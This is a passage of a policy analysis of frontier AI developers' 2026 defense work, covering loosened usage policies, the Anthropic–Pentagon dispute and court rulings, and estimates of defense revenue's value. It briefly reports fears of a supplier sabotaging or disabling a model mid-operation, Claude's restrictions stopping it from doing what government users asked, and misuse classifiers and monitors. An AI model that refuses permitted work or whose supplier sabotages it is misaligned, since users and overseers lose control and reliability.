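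Small grants are harder to defend in mathematics. The expMath teams began work in January 2026, and by that autumn the frontier labs' own progress on the mathematics behind cryptography had alarmed the government. expMath had barely held its first evaluations by then, so it would be odd to credit the program with that progress. Its teams may still produce something the labs missed, but they are now competing with companies that can spend more on computing in a day than UCLA will receive in three years.

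The effect of training researchers is harder to measure and could be larger. A contract like UCLA's might support a dozen or more doctoral students, some of whom will probably join frontier developers. A single good researcher can affect how a company spends hundreds of millions of dollars. But the companies also hire many people DARPA never funded, and nobody has published a count of how many of their hires worked on its recent programs.

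It's also early. Andrew Carney, who ran the AI Cyber Challenge, pointed out that self-driving cars took years to reach the market after DARPA's first race for them in 2004. AI Forge may be a better test of the argument than expMath, because it focuses on problems that DARPA thinks companies neglect. If a university team found a reliable way to tell when a model is about to fail, developers could use it in both their commercial and military products.

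## Terms of use and the exclusion of Anthropic

A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models. Changing it takes no computing power and little staff time, so it's probably the easiest concession a developer can make to a defense customer. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic all loosened their policies for military or intelligence work between 2024 and early 2026. Anthropic kept two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. When it refused to drop them, the Pentagon tried to shut the company out of defense work.

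### How the rules loosened

Until January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses by name. The company then deleted those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or hurt people. It said the old wording had made it unclear whether some useful security work was allowed, and gave its cybersecurity work with DARPA as an example. Its agreement with CDAO came 17 months after the change.

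Meta's license for its Llama models prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, which made Scale AI's Defense Llama possible. A few days earlier, news outlets had reported that researchers linked to China's military had built on Llama, so the ban mainly restricted users who obeyed it. Meta gives Llama away, so direct sales to the military can't explain the change.

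In 2018, after employees protested its work on Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. It withdrew the promise in February 2025, when two of its senior executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security.

Anthropic loosened its terms more gradually. In June 2024 it let selected agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, but it still banned using Claude to design weapons or carry out malicious cyber operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

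The companies had received hardly any defense revenue, so it can't have driven these changes, but expected revenue may have. The companies were also trying to keep up with rivals, worried about China and, from late 2024, facing an incoming administration that wanted closer ties between technology companies and the military. The dates alone don't show which of these mattered most. The dispute of 2026 is more informative, because the Pentagon made an explicit demand and the developers had to answer it.

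### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and permit "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

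On weapons, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for this work and that a mistake could be very serious. On surveillance, he argued that the law hadn't kept up with the technology. For example, an agency can buy Americans' location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant. No one could read all these records, but a model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended.

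The Pentagon argued that Congress, the courts and its own rules already limit what it may do, and that a supplier shouldn't add more limits. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that the military needs "full access" to any model built into its sensitive systems. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the only brief supporting the government in the appeals court. The institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* restates the brief's main point, that a supplier able to withhold or put conditions on important technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

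This is a reasonable concern. If a hundred drones attacked a base and its commander wanted software to assign targets faster than people can, someone would have to decide, possibly in minutes, whether that counts as fully autonomous warfare under the contract. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic seems to have meant this as flexibility, but Michael described it as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

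For months Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft contract language, and the court described their negotiations as consistently respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they couldn't agree. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable," but said the department's many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel a company to supply the government. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that the product is both too dangerous to use and too important to lose.

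Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic."

### The wording OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks that night. The company says its three "red lines" are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two sound almost identical to Anthropic's limits, but the contract language is quite different.

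| Subject | What Anthropic asked for | What OpenAI accepted |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if it is legal | Compliance with surveillance law; from March, no intentional domestic surveillance |
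| Technical controls | No ability to block uses after delivery | Filters that OpenAI runs, on cloud systems only |

According to the extract OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use the system for any lawful purpose, as long as the use fits "applicable law," the military's operational needs and "well-established safety and oversight protocols." The limits that follow mostly refer to laws and Pentagon policies. Anthropic wanted its limits to apply even to uses that the law and Pentagon policy permitted.

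Critics think this difference leaves OpenAI's red lines with little force. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* says that, as far as its authors know, only Pentagon policy regulates autonomous weapons specifically. That policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, along with testing and senior review. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress, so a promise to follow it is weaker than a promise not to build such weapons with ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten also found nothing in the published terms to stop the Pentagon from using ChatGPT for a currently legal form of surveillance that worried Amodei.

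OpenAI replied that its contract refers to these laws and policies as they exist today, so the current standards would still bind the Pentagon if it later relaxed them. The blogger drew337494 quotes this answer in *Perfectly Transparent* and is unsure about it. The published text partly supports OpenAI on weapons, because it cites the directive by its 2023 date. But "applicable law" has no date and would ordinarily mean the law at the time of use. Only the full contract, which isn't public, could settle the point.

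OpenAI did get stronger terms on surveillance. After several days of criticism, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced additions that bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. That appears to cover the broker data Amodei was worried about. The exclusion of the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies came from the same round of changes. The Intercept reported that the company's changing explanations that week had raised more questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding. One weakness is the word "intentional," because an analyst who collects data on 10,000 Americans while searching for a foreign agent could say that surveilling the Americans wasn't the purpose.

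OpenAI relies on technology as well as the contract. It is "confident" that nobody can use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance because the models stay in the cloud and its own classifiers check for misuse. Cloud-only access rules out putting ChatGPT inside a missile, but a model in a data center can still choose targets for a weapon hundreds of miles away if the communications work. A classifier would have to detect this from the text it processes, and OpenAI hasn't published any tests of how well its classifiers do that.

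The clause also depends on the Pentagon's own oversight, which has been thin. The Government Accountability Office found that the department's Responsible AI Working Council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that in February 2026 the department had filled only three of its ten authorized responsible-AI jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). With so few people to apply the protocols, calling them "well-established" is an overstatement.

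The critics are right that the February wording mostly committed the Pentagon to rules it already had to obey. The March additions on surveillance go further, and OpenAI's filters could catch some misuse that contract terms alone would miss. Neither gives OpenAI the flat ban on autonomous weapons that Anthropic wanted.

Even less is public about Google's and xAI's terms. Both companies had accepted all lawful uses by early February, before Hegseth's ultimatum. The Pentagon hasn't released the text of their May agreements, so either company may have negotiated something like OpenAI's additions. Some Google and OpenAI employees disagreed with the Pentagon and filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

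### The two supply chain laws

Hegseth's designation rests on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law for the Pentagon | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Possible source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that creates the risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
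| What officials may bar | Supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Supplying information technology to the agency, directly or through its contractors |
| Where a company can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Latest ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, September 25, 2026 |

Congress passed the older law because it feared that foreign suppliers could hide malicious code or counterfeit parts in military systems. Before using it, the defense secretary has to decide in writing that milder measures won't work, and explain to congressional committees which ones he considered. The 2018 law normally requires officials to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but they can act first if they find an urgent national security need.

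Neither law supports all of Hegseth's announcement. An aircraft maker might have to remove Claude from a targeting system it builds for the Air Force, but it could still use Claude to write advertisements for civilian jets. *A statement from Dario Amodei*, dated March 5, says that the formal letter applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. Within days of the letter, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days and to write the restriction into contractors' current and future contracts.

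### The court cases

Anthropic filed both challenges on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the older law. Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means. On April 8, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it heard the case, so that designation stayed in force (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

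#### The August ruling for Anthropic

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation was invalid under the older law, which she read as covering covert sabotage, not an open disagreement about contract terms. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his authority.

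The government's evidence was weak. Its entire rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The government later stopped defending that claim and argued instead that the company might hide something in a future version. The Pentagon tests each new version before deciding whether to install it, and its lawyers offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate.

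Officials also didn't behave as if they feared sabotage. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, when the company's terms already contained the disputed restrictions. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Government agencies later worked with Anthropic on Mythos.

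The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees without discussing any milder measures. The department's rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it while negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to end all business with the company.

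The ruling didn't bring the Pentagon back as a customer. A week later, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

#### The September ruling for the Pentagon

The appeals court reached the opposite result under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the law doesn't require bad intent. In their reading, to "manipulate" a product can simply mean to control it skillfully, and to "deny" its use can mean declining to allow it. What matters is "what Anthropic does, not why," as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the opinion. (CCIA is a technology trade association that filed a brief on Anthropic's side.)

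The majority also accepted the Pentagon's practical concern about the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulation.

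Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law, which she read as targeting "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Software suppliers routinely restrict how customers use their products, so the definition could reach well beyond AI.

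The two courts could both be right about the statutes, because "an adversary" is a narrower phrase than "any person," but they disagree about why the Pentagon acted, and only one can be right about that. Lin reviewed a broader set of actions, including a government-wide ban that no contract dispute with the Pentagon could justify, and her finding of retaliation is convincing for those actions. The majority has a better argument about the Pentagon's own purchases, since a customer can sensibly refuse a product that comes with conditions it dislikes, though this mainly justifies buying from someone else.

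The fear of a sudden shutdown is also a poor explanation for why the Pentagon treated Anthropic differently from OpenAI. Every leading model, including Claude, can refuse a request because of its training, but the two disputed limits existed only in the written terms. The version of Claude for national security users had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, though it couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. If OpenAI's own filters work on the classified networks as it describes, the Pentagon dropped a supplier that had no means of interfering and chose one that has some. But OpenAI gave up the right to forbid a lawful use, which suggests the Pentagon cared more about who has the final say than about technical reliability.

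#### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also says that Hegseth invoked urgency in a single sentence to skip the notice that the 2018 law requires. It argues that it received less due process than alleged foreign terrorist organizations, which get notice before a designation unless the government shows a particular need for secrecy or speed. Finally, it cites Hegseth's attacks on its "ideology" as evidence of retaliation.

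By late November, the court hadn't announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that it probably will, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. The conflict with Lin's ruling and the broad consequences for contractors also help Anthropic. Still, appeals courts grant very few requests for rehearing, and three successes don't show how many similar requests failed.

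### Where the Pentagon's leverage came from

The CDAO agreement itself gave the Pentagon very little leverage. CDAO had obligated only about $2 million to Anthropic, and the company offered to keep supplying Claude "at nominal cost" while the military moved to another model. Anthropic earns billions, so it wouldn't change its terms of use for a payment of that size, although it might for the much larger sales that could follow.

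Contractors mattered far more, because companies that sell to the Pentagon make up a large part of the American economy and many of them use Claude for work unrelated to defense. Defense contractors began reviewing their reliance on Anthropic as soon as Hegseth made his announcement, and many looked for ways to end it. Several law firms advised clients with Pentagon contracts to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. A contractor with a $1 billion aircraft program and a $5 million Claude subscription would give up Claude to protect the program, without waiting for a court ruling.

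Taken literally, Hegseth's order would also have cut Anthropic off from its suppliers. Amazon and Google rent the company much of the computing it needs to train and run Claude, and both sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If they had obeyed, Anthropic could have lost that computing as well as its customers. The government later conceded that the order had no legal basis, but it stayed in effect for almost four weeks before Lin blocked it.

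The designation also damaged Anthropic's ordinary sales. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about it, and investors had similar concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that billions of dollars in 2026 revenue were at risk. The government argued that the company's rapid growth that spring showed the stigma had done no real harm. Lin gave this argument little weight because her injunction had already blocked most of the measures by then.

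So a buyer with little money of its own can put a great deal of other companies' money at risk. Even so, the threat didn't make Anthropic give up either of its two limits. The company had accepted most of the Pentagon's position in 2025, before anyone threatened a designation. Google, xAI and OpenAI had also accepted all lawful uses for at least some work before Hegseth's February ultimatum. In these cases, the developers seem to have responded to ordinary commercial pressures, such as the hope of larger contracts and the fear of losing them to a rival. Some executives may simply have agreed with the Pentagon that elected governments should decide how to use the technology.

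Competition strengthened the Pentagon's position, because a fourth supplier has little to gain by rejecting a term that three similar suppliers have already accepted. But OpenAI had some bargaining power too. Altman got the additions on surveillance within days of signing, when the military was at war and had just banned the model it relied on. The Pentagon had good reason to agree, because public criticism threatened a deal it needed.

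The designation may affect other companies more than it affected Anthropic. Trade associations told the courts that their members fear similar treatment, and Law360 summarizes Anthropic's petition as a warning that American companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands. If the September ruling stands, a smaller developer would have to consider whether it could survive months of litigation and lost customers, a risk Anthropic could afford to take. A startup with 50 employees and one large defense contractor as a customer would probably agree to the Pentagon's demands.

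## How much the money adds to developers' resources

Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon because it was already getting far more money from other customers and investors than from the military. The same is true of the other three developers, though the margins vary. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of how much defense money could add to each developer's resources.

### The defense share and the time gained

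The defense share is f = D/R, where D is a developer's annual revenue from defense and intelligence agencies and R is its total annual resources. It helps to convert this share into time. Suppose a developer's spending grows by a factor of g each year, and defense money raises that spending by a fraction f. The developer then reaches any given level of spending t years sooner than it otherwise would, where g^t = 1 + f. Solving for t gives:

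time gained = ln(1 + f) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For example, if a developer normally doubles its spending every year and defense money doubles it once more, the developer gains one year.

Anthropic is a good example because its accounts are now public. Suppose CDAO had paid the company half of the $200 million ceiling each year, so D is $100 million. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026), so R is double that, or $32.6 billion. A reasonable value for g is 3, since OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. The defense share is then about 0.3%, and the time gained is about one day.

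The choice of g, the yearly growth in spending, doesn't matter much. Anthropic would gain a day and a half if spending doubled each year and about 17 hours if it grew fivefold. The roughly $2 million that CDAO is known to have obligated would have gained the company half an hour.

For a 10% share, Anthropic would need about $3.3 billion a year from defense customers, or 16 times the agreement's full ceiling. That would gain it about a month, which could matter to a company trying to release a model before its rivals, but no public contract with a frontier developer is anywhere near that size.

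### OpenAI, Google and xAI

The results are similar for the other developers. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports revenue of $10 billion for OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, which is $40 billion at an annual rate. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025. For xAI, the most relevant sum is the $85.7 billion that its owner, SpaceX, raised by selling shares to the public in June, a figure given in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

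The table assumes that each developer gets $100 million a year from the Pentagon and that spending triples each year.

| Developer | Annual resources counted | R | Defense share | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revenue | $32.6 billion | 0.31% | 24 hours |
| Anthropic | 2026 revenue plus capital raised | About $236 billion | 0.04% | 3 hours |
| OpenAI | Revenue | $40 billion | 0.25% | 20 hours |
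| OpenAI | Revenue plus capital raised | $162 billion | 0.06% | 5 hours |
| Google | Alphabet's revenue | About $400 billion | 0.03% | 2 hours |
| xAI | SpaceX's share sale | $85.7 billion | 0.12% | 9 hours |

Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May. Anthropic (2026) announced that in November it received $91.6 billion from its first public share sale and about $26 billion from selling shares to seven technology companies. The total in the table adds these sums to about $54 billion of revenue for the year, assuming sales continue at their October pace. OpenAI's capital is the $122 billion it raised at a valuation of $852 billion, according to AlgeriaTech.

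The rows that include capital probably make the defense share look too small, because companies raise money to spend over several years. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed for its share sale and still had $131 billion of it. The revenue rows are fairer to the resource hypothesis. But Anthropic's unspent cash is also evidence against the hypothesis, since a company with $131 billion isn't putting off experiments for lack of another $100 million.

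OpenAI has more use for extra cash. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion in revenue, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Investors covered most of the difference, but they might not always be willing to. Even so, $100 million would have covered only about 26 hours of OpenAI's spending that year.

The result for xAI depends on whether SpaceX's money is counted. If xAI relied only on its own sales of, say, $2 billion a year, $100 million would be a 5% share and would gain it about 16 days. But SpaceX has plenty of other income that it can move to its AI business. The State of AI says that Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, has reportedly agreed to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing. At that rate, SpaceX would receive $100 million from Anthropic about every two and a half days.

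SpaceX also has large defense contracts unrelated to AI. In April 2025 the Space Force chose it for about $5.9 billion of rocket launches over several years. If that comes to $1.2 billion a year, it is about 1.4% of what SpaceX raised in June and would be worth four or five days. SpaceX has to spend most of the money on the launches, so only the profit could help train Grok.

### What the formula leaves out

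Only the margin on a contract, the revenue left after the cost of serving the customer, can pay for research. Anthropic's margin was about 40% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which leaves a margin of about 85%. A $100 million contract would therefore leave Anthropic between $40 million and $85 million, before paying for sales staff and secure installations.

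On the other hand, comparing the money with all of a developer's resources could be misleading, since only part of those resources goes to research. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of the year. That figure probably includes some staff and other costs, because the company's total compute and infrastructure expense was only $8.9 billion. If Anthropic put the whole $40 million to $85 million into research, its annual research budget would grow by 0.2 to 0.4%, a gain of 16 to 36 hours. The two corrections roughly cancel out, so one day is still a decent estimate.

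The formula also assumes that a developer can turn money into computing power right away. Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, demand was higher than the company had expected, and it took a $5 billion charge for hardware it had to buy at a premium. The charge contributed to an operating loss of more than half a billion dollars.

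When chips are this scarce, a new defense contract may add very little to a developer's resources. Suppose Anthropic has one spare cluster of chips, and both a bank and the Army want to use it at the same price. If the Army gets it, Anthropic's defense revenue rises, but its total revenue is the same as if the bank had gotten it. If Anthropic takes chips from its researchers to serve the Army, the contract could slow research for a while. Defense money adds its full margin only if the developer has idle chips or can buy more at the usual price.

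Commitments for future capacity are also much larger than the prototype agreements. By the end of October 2026, Anthropic had signed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expected to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is about $300 million a day, so half the ceiling of the CDAO agreement would cover about eight hours.

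Staff may be an even tighter limit. Nolan reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September. If 50 of them worked on a defense contract, the contract would occupy about 0.9% of the staff and bring in 0.3% of the revenue. People with both security clearances and experience with frontier models are especially hard to replace. A company might still consider this a good use of staff if it expects much larger orders later or wants to help the military regardless of the revenue.

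D doesn't include some benefits, such as the test datasets and mission briefings that the 2025 agreements allow. These could save a developer a lot of work on a military product but probably little on a general model, since Anthropic and OpenAI already learn from many commercial customers.

### What Anthropic told the court it could lose

The best public evidence about actual defense revenue comes from Anthropic's lawsuit. Company executives described the likely damage in March 2026 court declarations, which Reuters summarized in a report published by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of Anthropic's public sector business, expected the company to lose more than $150 million a year in recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. The company had expected more than $500 million a year from the whole public sector, and Ramasamy warned that this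 revenue could shrink or disappear if defense contractors cut ties. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said the company could lose "multiple billions of dollars" across the whole business in 2026.

| Revenue at risk | Annual amount | Share of $32.6 billion | Equivalent in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | $150 million | 0.5% | 1.5 days |
| The whole public sector | $500 million | 1.5% | 5 days |
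| The whole business, if "multiple billions" means $3 billion | $3 billion | 9% | About a month |

The $150 million is 75 times what CDAO had obligated to Anthropic. Part of the difference is revenue the company only expected, and part is presumably sales through Palantir, Amazon and other partners. For Anthropic, at least, the assumed $100 million a year for D is about right.

Anthropic was much smaller when the executives signed the declarations. Its annualized revenue in February was roughly $14 billion, according to Particle News. The Pentagon contracts were worth about 1% of that, or three and a half days of revenue, and the public sector as a whole nearly 4%, or 12 days. Ramasamy said the annual rate of public sector sales had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and that the company projected multiple billions of dollars in such sales over the next five years.

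Anthropic wanted the court to block the designation, so it had good reason to present the damage as serious. If the executives' statements were biased, they probably overstated defense revenue. Rao gave a somewhat larger figure for Pentagon work, saying that "hundreds of millions" in 2026 revenue could be at risk. Even $300 million would have been about 2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue that February.

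### Revenue after the designation

Anthropic kept growing quickly after the designation, which is evidence against the resource hypothesis. Its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the last two figures, and the first is the first-half total minus the second quarter.) By the end of October, annualized revenue was about $81 billion, nearly six times the February rate.

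Anthropic didn't need Pentagon revenue to keep growing, but its growth doesn't show that the dispute cost it nothing. Its 2026 revenue should be about $54 billion. If the blacklisting cost it $3 billion, it would otherwise have had $57 billion, and that difference wouldn't be visible in figures that more than doubled in a single quarter.

Other factors also complicate the evidence. The military moved off Claude gradually, so Anthropic may have had some Pentagon revenue well into the summer, and the NSA reportedly kept using Mythos. In early March, Anthropic told its customers that the designation under the older law covered only Claude's direct use in Pentagon contracts. Later that month, Judge Lin blocked that designation and most of the government's other measures. Anthropic's statement and the ruling probably reassured some customers. The October figure is the most informative because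 by then the Pentagon had replaced Claude in nearly all its classified systems.

Anthropic's growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, from 144% in the second. The dispute probably wasn't the cause, because the company grew fastest in the months right after the designation. Mowshowitz blames stronger competing models and customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's own models, among other things. Price cuts and discounts also cost the company about $600 million, according to Nolan. In June, it took its two newest models offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, Fortune (2026) reported. Any slowdown that order caused came from government regulation, not from lost defense sales.

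Rao had also warned that the government's actions would undermine investors' confidence and make it more expensive to raise money. But Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, at a valuation of $965 billion, while the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation was in force. In November it priced its shares above the range it had proposed. The designation evidently didn't deter Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which were among the companies that bought shares privately, even though all three have their own agreements to supply AI to the Pentagon's classified networks.

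### How much the Pentagon's budgets could add

The prototype agreements are much smaller than the Pentagon's planned spending on AI and autonomous weapons. Its 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. Of that, about $9.4 billion was for uncrewed aircraft, and $1.2 billion was for software and for connecting different kinds of vehicles.

For 2027 the Pentagon requested far more, $1.5 trillion in total, including $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics," according to DefenseScoop (2026). Contested logistics means supplying forces under attack. Most of this money is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office whose budget would rise from $225.9 million in 2026 to $54.6 billion in 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

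The money is still only a request, and Breaking Defense (2026) noted that most of it depends on reconciliation, a special procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills with a simple majority. Puresource News says that only about $1 billion of the group's money is in the regular budget and that the group would have up to five years to obligate the rest.

Very little of the $54.6 billion would go to frontier developers. The money is for building and buying drones, training operators, supplying them in the field and defending bases, according to *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations' military budgets*. A cheap drone needs a small model that runs on its own chip and recognizes a truck in a few milliseconds, which is very different from ChatGPT. Under its Pentagon agreement, OpenAI has also promised to keep its models off such devices. A frontier model could still help plan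 missions, coordinate groups of drones from a data center or write the drones' software.

Nobody has published a figure for this part of the budget, so any estimate depends on guesses. The estimates here assume that Congress approves the whole $54.6 billion and that OpenAI, Google and xAI split the frontier-model work evenly. The last two columns use OpenAI's revenue of $40 billion a year.

| Part of the budget spent on frontier models | Spent over | Each developer gets per year | Defense share | Time gained |
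|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 years | $18 million | 0.05% | 4 hours |
| 2% | 3 years | $121 million | 0.3% | 1 day |
| 10% | 1 year | $1.8 billion | 4.6% | 15 days |

The middle row seems the most realistic, and it matches the $100 million used earlier. The last row is close to an upper limit. Software and integration made up about 9% of the 2026 autonomy request, so the frontier developers would have to win about all of that work and receive the money in a single year. The money would be a much smaller share of Google's revenue than the table suggests, because Google's revenue is ten times OpenAI's.

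Other budgets, including those of the military services and the intelligence agencies, could add to these sums. But by IBM's count, all federal agencies together had obligated $7.2 billion to AI contracts, less than half of Anthropic's revenue for one quarter.

Large future orders could help developers now if investors pay more for shares because they expect those orders. Anthropic went public at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, about 18 times its annualized revenue. If investors had expected another $500 million a year from the public sector and valued it at the same multiple, the company would have been worth about $9 billion more. Selling the same number of shares in November would then have raised roughly $700 million more, which exceeds a year of the added revenue.

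That is only about 0.6% of what the company raised. Investors also value commercial revenue at a multiple, so defense revenue makes up roughly the same share of a company's value as of its sales. Its share of the value would be larger only if investors thought government customers were more loyal than others or likely to grow faster. After what happened to Claude, they have reason to doubt that government customers are more loyal.

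### Secret contracts

Secret contracts could make any estimate from public records far too low, but total intelligence budgets give some idea of how large those contracts could be. The US spends more than $100 billion a year on intelligence, including military intelligence. For Anthropic to have had a 10% defense share from secret contracts alone, the agencies would have had to pay it about 3% of that money, which also covers satellites, buildings and tens of thousands of people.

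Anthropic's accounts make a hidden share of that size unlikely. Its five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Nolan reports, an average of about $1.7 billion each. A secret customer outside the top five could have paid no more than that average, about 5% of revenue, which would be worth 16 days. An agency could be one of the top five, but US accounting rules require a public company to disclose any customer that brings in at least 10% of its revenue, and they count the whole federal government as a single customer.

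This argument is weakest on purchases made through other companies. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the accounts may not show which of those buyers are intelligence agencies. Those sales could easily include a few hundred million dollars of hidden defense revenue. Several billion is much harder to believe, because Anthropic's executives projected little more than $500 million from the entire public sector, and they knew about its classified work and had good reason to stress what the company could lose.

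Much less is known about OpenAI, which hasn't published accounts like Anthropic's. It would need $4 billion a year from secret and public contracts combined to have a 10% defense share.

### The signal to other buyers

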